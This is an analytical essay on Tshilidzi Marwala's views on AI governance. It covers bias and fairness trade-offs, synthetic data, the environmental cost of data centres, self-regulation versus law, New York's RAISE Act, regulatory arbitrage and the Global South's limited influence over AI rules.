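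Marwala's definition of "unavoidable" is too broad, since it covers both this mathematical conflict and the limits of today's technology. A company could call a bias unavoidable when it was merely expensive to remove. This matters more because every path in his procedure ends in deployment. When a system discriminates and the bias is avoidable, developers reduce it, measure what remains and report that to users. If the bias is unavoidable, they only measure and report it.

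Marwala compares bias to the side effects of a drug, which call for testing before release, informed consent and monitoring afterwards. But drug regulators can also refuse approval, and patients can decline a drug, while defendants usually can't decline a risk score. He comes closer to the medical model when he recommends that independent ethics committees authorise AI in critical situations. In 2025 he asked regulators to replace the goal of eliminating bias with "risk-based realism", including assessments that document how representative the data are and which fairness trade-offs the developers made. These assessments would at least show the public which kind of fairness the developers had chosen.

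### Memorisation, data and processors

Marwala contrasts memorisation, which is storing large amounts of information, with thinking, which he defines as solving problems in new ways. In chapter 2 he lists over-fitting and under-fitting among the challenges of balancing them. An over-fitted model learns random quirks of its training data and does badly on new cases, while an under-fitted model is too simple to learn the real pattern. He covers standard remedies, including cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training, and regularisation, which penalises complexity. In *AI is Not a High-Precision Technology*, a September 2024 article for the United Nations University, he says that AI which is too precise may be memorising. This concern applies to precision on the training data, since high precision on new cases is a success. The trade-off between over-fitting and under-fitting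 is real for a given model and dataset, but engineers can largely settle it by testing, and better data can ease it.

Using synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data, involves a trade-off between values as well as a technical one. Such data can protect patients' privacy but may misrepresent their illnesses. Marwala called them a last resort in *Algorithm Bias*, a July 2023 article for the United Nations University, because developers can't reliably make an unrepresentative set of African faces representative by generating more faces from it. Two months later, *The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich, 2023) was more positive, citing privacy, more data for research and the potential to reduce bias. The views are compatible if developers judge each use separately, since synthetic records may be good enough for testing hospital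 software but not for training it to recognise a rare disease.

The University of Johannesburg's abstract for Marwala's book describes the choice between central and graphics processing units as a "technical decision". Central processors handle varied tasks, graphics processors do many similar calculations at once, and data centres use both. The choice also involves values, because computing consumes energy and water. In *The Algorithmic Thirst*, a May 2025 article for the United Nations University, Marwala warns that saving energy can backfire if it strains water supplies. Cooling by evaporation, for example, can save electricity but use up water that a dry region needs. He recommends planning energy and water use together, placing data centres near wind or solar power and designing chips that produce less heat. He also co-wrote *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and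 colleagues, 2026), which estimates that the world's data centres used 448 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 for AI and other work, about as much as France, according to Changing Times' *UN University researchers urge action to combat the environmental impacts of AI*. The report recommends using AI where the benefits clearly outweigh the environmental cost, which means deciding whether a task needs AI before choosing a processor.

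## Who should make the rules, according to the book?

In chapters 12 to 14, Marwala discusses who should decide questions such as which kind of fairness a risk score should meet and how much a developer must disclose about a model. He compares four kinds of rule, then self-regulation (rules that companies or an industry write and apply to themselves) with government regulation, and finally local rules with global ones. He wants a mix in the last two cases. According to the book's abstract, self-regulation "must coexist with government control", and globalisation and localisation "must be reconciled". Wanting a mix doesn't settle who should do what, which he discusses more fully in his articles and speeches.

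### Laws, regulations, policies and standards

Chapter 12 has a section on each of these four instruments. People often use the words loosely, but the usual distinctions are as follows.

| Instrument | What it is | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A binding rule that a legislature passes or courts develop | Gives people rights they can enforce | Slow to change, and often too general for technical questions |
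| Regulation | A detailed binding rule that a public body makes under a law | More specific than a law and easier to update | Depends on the body's expertise and powers |
| Policy | A statement of what a government or organisation intends to do | Quick to adopt, and helps many bodies work towards one aim | Usually gives nobody a remedy if the organisation ignores it |
| Standard | An agreed technical specification or procedure | Precise, and usable across borders | Usually voluntary, and large companies can dominate the drafting |

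(The European Union uses "regulation" differently, for a law that applies directly in every member state, such as its AI Act.)

A country that wants AI to help diagnose disease could use all four. The health ministry's policy might be to bring the technology into every public hospital. A law could entitle patients to have a doctor review the result, a regulation could set a minimum accuracy, and a standard could specify how to measure it. These instruments don't conflict the way privacy and accuracy can, because strengthening the law doesn't require weakening the standard. The choice is where to put each rule. If legislators wrote the minimum accuracy into the law, it could soon be out of date, and if they left it to a voluntary standard, developers could ignore it.

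South Africa's recent experience shows how provisional a policy can be. According to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the government published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it barely two weeks later. Because the policy was only a draft, its withdrawal removed no legal rights, but it left the country without an agreed direction for the laws and regulations that might follow. Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia already had national policies.

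### Self-regulation and government regulation

The case for self-regulation is that companies know their own systems and can change an internal rule in days. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, accept that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into good technical requirements. Marwala's list of symbols for his formulas includes the "flexibility of self-regulation", so he counts flexibility as an advantage too.

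But a company that writes its own safety test profits from passing it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that voluntary schemes cannot replace regulators with real enforcement powers. It also wants regulators and independent organisations to lead the development of the tests, because companies could otherwise choose measures that are easy to satisfy. Government regulation also covers companies that would never join a voluntary scheme, and voters can remove the politicians responsible for it.

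Governments, for their part, may depend on the industry for expertise. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre in Toronto, warns in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that this can put pressure on lawmakers to leave decisions to companies. Tammik reports that Marwala raised another problem in an October 2023 lecture, saying that decision-makers could not keep up with the technology.

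Both sides have strong enough arguments to make a mix attractive, but "coexist" could describe very different arrangements. Hadfield and Clark, for example, propose that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. These regulators would compete to find efficient ways to meet goals the government sets. They might also compete for customers by being lenient, so the government would still need enough expertise to supervise them. When they made this proposal, which gives private business a large role, Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark worked at Anthropic.

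Wu (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, finds that the technology industry increasingly acts as a co-regulator in both the United States and China, despite their different political systems. A call for coexistence therefore fits almost any current arrangement, including one where companies have most of the influence. To be useful, the advice has to specify who writes the rules, who checks compliance and who can impose a penalty.

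Marwala's proposals from 2024 partly answer this question. His five-page April brief describes the purpose of governance as optimising AI's advantages while minimising its risks. The following month, he set out a more detailed framework in *We Need Effective Governance to Shape AI for Good* (2024), first published in *The Japan Times*. The framework starts with shared values such as transparency, truth and privacy, adds incentives and institutions to promote them, and applies them to data, algorithms, computing and applications. He also excludes individual rights from balancing, saying that AI's collective benefits should never override them.

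The incentives come from mechanism design, a branch of economics about designing rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. For example, if public hospitals bought only diagnostic systems that had passed an independent audit, developers would have a commercial reason to seek one. Marwala recommended this approach at the ICEGOV conference in October 2024. He told the audience that morality and values cannot be legislated, and asked whether transparency should be (Mackay, 2024, *Addressing AI bias a moral imperative, says Prof Marwala*). Incentives are a sensible way to combine companies' knowledge with public goals, although a government still has to decide what to reward.

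### The order of balance, governance and law

Marwala's July 2026 article for the United Nations University gives the clearest account of how his three layers, law, governance and balance, should fit together. He starts by observing that when an AI system does harm, lawyers ask who is liable, technologists discuss the design and ethicists debate the morality, mostly without talking to one another. Each layer covers a gap in the others. Law seldom prevents harm because it usually arrives afterwards. Governance can come earlier, but it is often unenforceable without legal authority. Neither is much help without balance, which requires policymakers to face the conflict between their aims.

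One of his examples is a welfare applicant who wants to contest an automated decision. Filled out a little, it shows how the steps connect:

1. Balance identifies the trade-off. A faster system might be harder to explain, so policymakers decide how much speed to give up for decisions that staff and applicants can understand.
2. Governance builds that choice into the system and the agency. Developers make the decisions explainable and auditable from the start, and the agency keeps records and monitors errors.
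3. Law makes the arrangement enforceable. The applicant can challenge the decision, and a court can establish who is responsible.

If the agency skips the second step, the applicant has a right to appeal but no record to base the appeal on. If legislators skip the third step, the agency can ignore its own procedures.

Marwala wants policymakers to settle the trade-offs before legislators draft a law. He also wants engineers to know which legal rights a governance framework must protect before they build it. This approach would discourage laws that promise maximum safety, speed and openness at once. But legislators often discover a trade-off only when they try to write a precise rule and the people affected object. Technology can also change a trade-off after the law has passed. Legislators could allow for both problems by putting the basic right in the law and the technical threshold in a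 regulation that officials must review.

He also uses "governance" inconsistently. He treats law and governance as separate layers but says in the same article that AI law should be an integral part of AI governance. The second usage is the common one, and the Global Center on AI Governance's *What is AI Governance?* follows it.

The article is more critical of self-regulation than the book's abstract is. Marwala still credits industry with technical knowledge and quick responses, but he now writes that self-regulation without democratic backing and enforceable accountability "is not true governance" and that such rules only reflect preferences. Industry rules and law can still coexist, because a company can write detailed rules under a law that holds it to them. But accountability is now a requirement for any acceptable balance between the two, so a company can't make up for its absence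 by being especially flexible.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a good test of such a mix. According to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, the act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They must publish safety frameworks that explain how they manage serious risks, and they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

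The act meets Marwala's minimum conditions, since an elected legislature passed it and the state can punish violations. It also uses the developers' knowledge by having them write the frameworks. However, it leaves them much of the decision about how to weigh safety against the speed of development, which Marwala would have policymakers make first. New York's approach may be wiser while nobody knows the right thresholds, because the frameworks and incident reports will give legislators evidence for setting them later, but it works only if legislators return to the question.

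The fines are small for companies of this size: one million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer above the threshold, and delaying a major product for safety reasons could easily cost more. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, but only if the public learns that something went wrong. Independent audits would help, and Illinois will require them every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the law as the first in any US state to do so. Adding audits in New York would bring its mix closer to Marwala's, with companies writing the detailed rules, outsiders checking them and the state imposing penalties.

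### Local and global rules

In chapter 14, Marwala compares local and global AI governance. In most of his articles, "local" means national rules, but it can also refer to a state or city. This distinction matters because, as Wu explains, US states have led on AI regulation while the federal government has taken a limited role, and China's local governments have done much of the experimenting.

The main argument for global rules is that AI crosses borders easily. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 article for the United Nations University, Marwala compares developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. If one country demands strict safety tests and another doesn't, developers can move, and governments may relax their rules to keep them. Differing rules also favour the largest companies, which can afford lawyers in every jurisdiction.

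But different rules don't always lead to a race to the bottom. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company subject to both may find it simplest to meet the shorter deadline everywhere. Moving also helps a developer less when a law applies to everyone who sells in a market, wherever they are based. Arbitrage is most dangerous when a country regulates only the companies on its own territory, or when a model developed elsewhere can do harm in a country where no one sells it.

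Local rules can account for differences that a global rule would overlook. *Global Minds Local Governance*, an article on the *Illinois Law Review*'s site, supports international cooperation but accepts that rules for healthcare, policing and military uses may vary with national law and values. Language is another reason for local rules. In his ICEGOV keynote, Marwala described how AI struggles with Ju/'hoansi San, a southern African language with only tens of thousands of speakers. This failure would barely change the results under a global standard that measured average accuracy across all users, but a regulator in the region would have good reason to test for it.

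Data is a harder case because Marwala has argued in both directions. Tammik reports that Marwala wanted data on climate and sustainable development to flow freely across borders so that scientists could build better models. In *A Call to Action on AI and the Future of Economic Governance*, published by the United Nations University in June 2025, he complains that most of Africa's data travels to servers abroad, which raises costs and threatens privacy, and he calls for investment in local data centres. The two positions are compatible if governments treat rainfall records differently from medical records. This suggests that it is better to ask who would gain and who could be harmed by sharing each kind of data than to look for one midpoint between global and local.

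According to Mackay, Marwala told the ICEGOV audience that the answer lay in an "optimal combination" and not at the extremes. An extreme can still be right for a single issue. For example, countries could all use the same form for reporting AI incidents, while each decided for itself which languages a public service must support. The combination would then come from assigning each issue to the level that can handle it best.

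His arbitrage article is more practical. He thinks a single global regulator is unlikely because governments see AI as important to national power, and proposes "regulatory interoperability" instead. Countries would recognise one another's core safety standards and align their laws with international technical standards. To enter a market, developers would need a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they trained, tested and monitored a model. He cites the standard shipping container and the Basel Accords, which partly harmonised banking rules, as evidence that countries can coordinate without a world government.

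Mutual recognition would save developers from repeating the same tests in dozens of countries. But it could also shift regulatory arbitrage to certification, since a developer might get certified in the most lenient country and then sell everywhere. Countries would need to inspect one another's certifiers and be able to suspend recognition. Marwala points out that poorer countries have the most to gain from borrowing a ready-made standard, but warns that standards may reflect the priorities of the few who write them.

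### The Global South

The book's contents list has no chapter on relations between the Global North (the richer countries) and the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, that have had less say in AI and its rules). The closest chapter is on global and local governance, which is a different question from how much influence each country has. France and Kenya could both prefer local rules, for example, but France has far more influence on the global ones through the European Union.

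Marwala addresses the inequality in his articles. In his June 2025 article, he cites a Brookings Institution report that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which Africa, Oceania and parts of Asia would get $1.2 trillion, or less than 8%. He blames gaps in infrastructure, policy and trust, and calls it a paradox that those who could gain most from AI often face the highest barriers to using it.

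His remedy is for these countries to build AI as well as buy it. In his ICEGOV keynote, he said the Global South should actively innovate, citing AI for water management in South Africa and for tutoring in Tanzania. He developed the idea in *Open-source AI and the Choice Before Us*, a June 2026 article for the United Nations University. Open-source AI lets others examine and adapt a model, so a health ministry could adjust one to local conditions without paying continuing licence fees. He describes the debate over openness as one about power, because whoever builds a system also chooses the assumptions in it.

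Marwala doesn't think openness is enough. People can misuse open models, and most leading models, open or closed, come from a few countries and reflect those countries' languages and assumptions. A ministry that adapts a foreign model still depends on choices the model's developers made during training. He therefore wants investment in education, research and computing infrastructure, and better oversight.

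Marwala favours shared principles for Africa's rules, with local adaptation. In *Expert-Speak*, a December 2024 article for the United Nations University, he calls for African standards that respect the continent's languages and cultures, and for African countries to harmonise their regulations. Harmonised rules would make it easier for a small developer to sell in several countries. They could also give African governments more influence over foreign companies, which may be less willing to ignore a whole continent than one small market.

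### Balance between unequal parties

The parties in AI governance often have unequal power, though the language of balance can suggest otherwise. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, similarly finds that most developing countries have a large stake in AI's future but little influence over it.

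Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that Western countries and corporations dominate rule-making and often sideline the priorities of the Global Majority, a term for most of the world's people that largely overlaps with the Global South. They connect this to unequal education, infrastructure and access to decision-making, which keep countries dependent. Adeleke (2025), in *Regulatory Frameworks for AI Governance*, traces the imbalance to colonial history and argues that governance cannot be fair unless the Global South has a central role.

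A made-up negotiation shows why this is a problem for Marwala's method. Suppose shared AI rules would bring two countries benefits worth 100 in total. Without an agreement, a country with large AI companies would get 60 and a country that imports its AI would get 10, so the agreement creates an extra 30. If they split the extra equally, they end up with 75 and 25. This is a Pareto improvement because both are better off, and the equal split looks balanced, but the gap between them is still 50. The stronger country might also get more than half of the extra benefit, because it would have more than the other country if the talks failed.

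One of the two replies in Marwala's writing is that the people AI is most likely to affect should have a say in decisions about it. In 2026 he also called for more representative standards bodies. Wider participation would get neglected problems discussed, but it wouldn't by itself give poorer countries the power to refuse a bad agreement.

His proposals for building capacity answer the objection better. If the importing country could develop useful AI of its own, it might get 30 without an agreement instead of 10. The agreement would then add 10, and splitting that equally would give the countries 65 and 35, shrinking the gap from 50 to 30. Open models, local data centres and trained researchers help because they improve what a country can do if negotiations fail.

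But someone has to pay for that capacity. If richer countries paid and got nothing in return, the change would not be a Pareto improvement. Marwala needs a separate argument that they should pay, and he begins one in the ICEGOV keynote, where he calls inclusion a matter of "economic and social justice". In his June 2025 article, he puts more of the responsibility on African governments and businesses, urging them to invest before others shape the continent's future.
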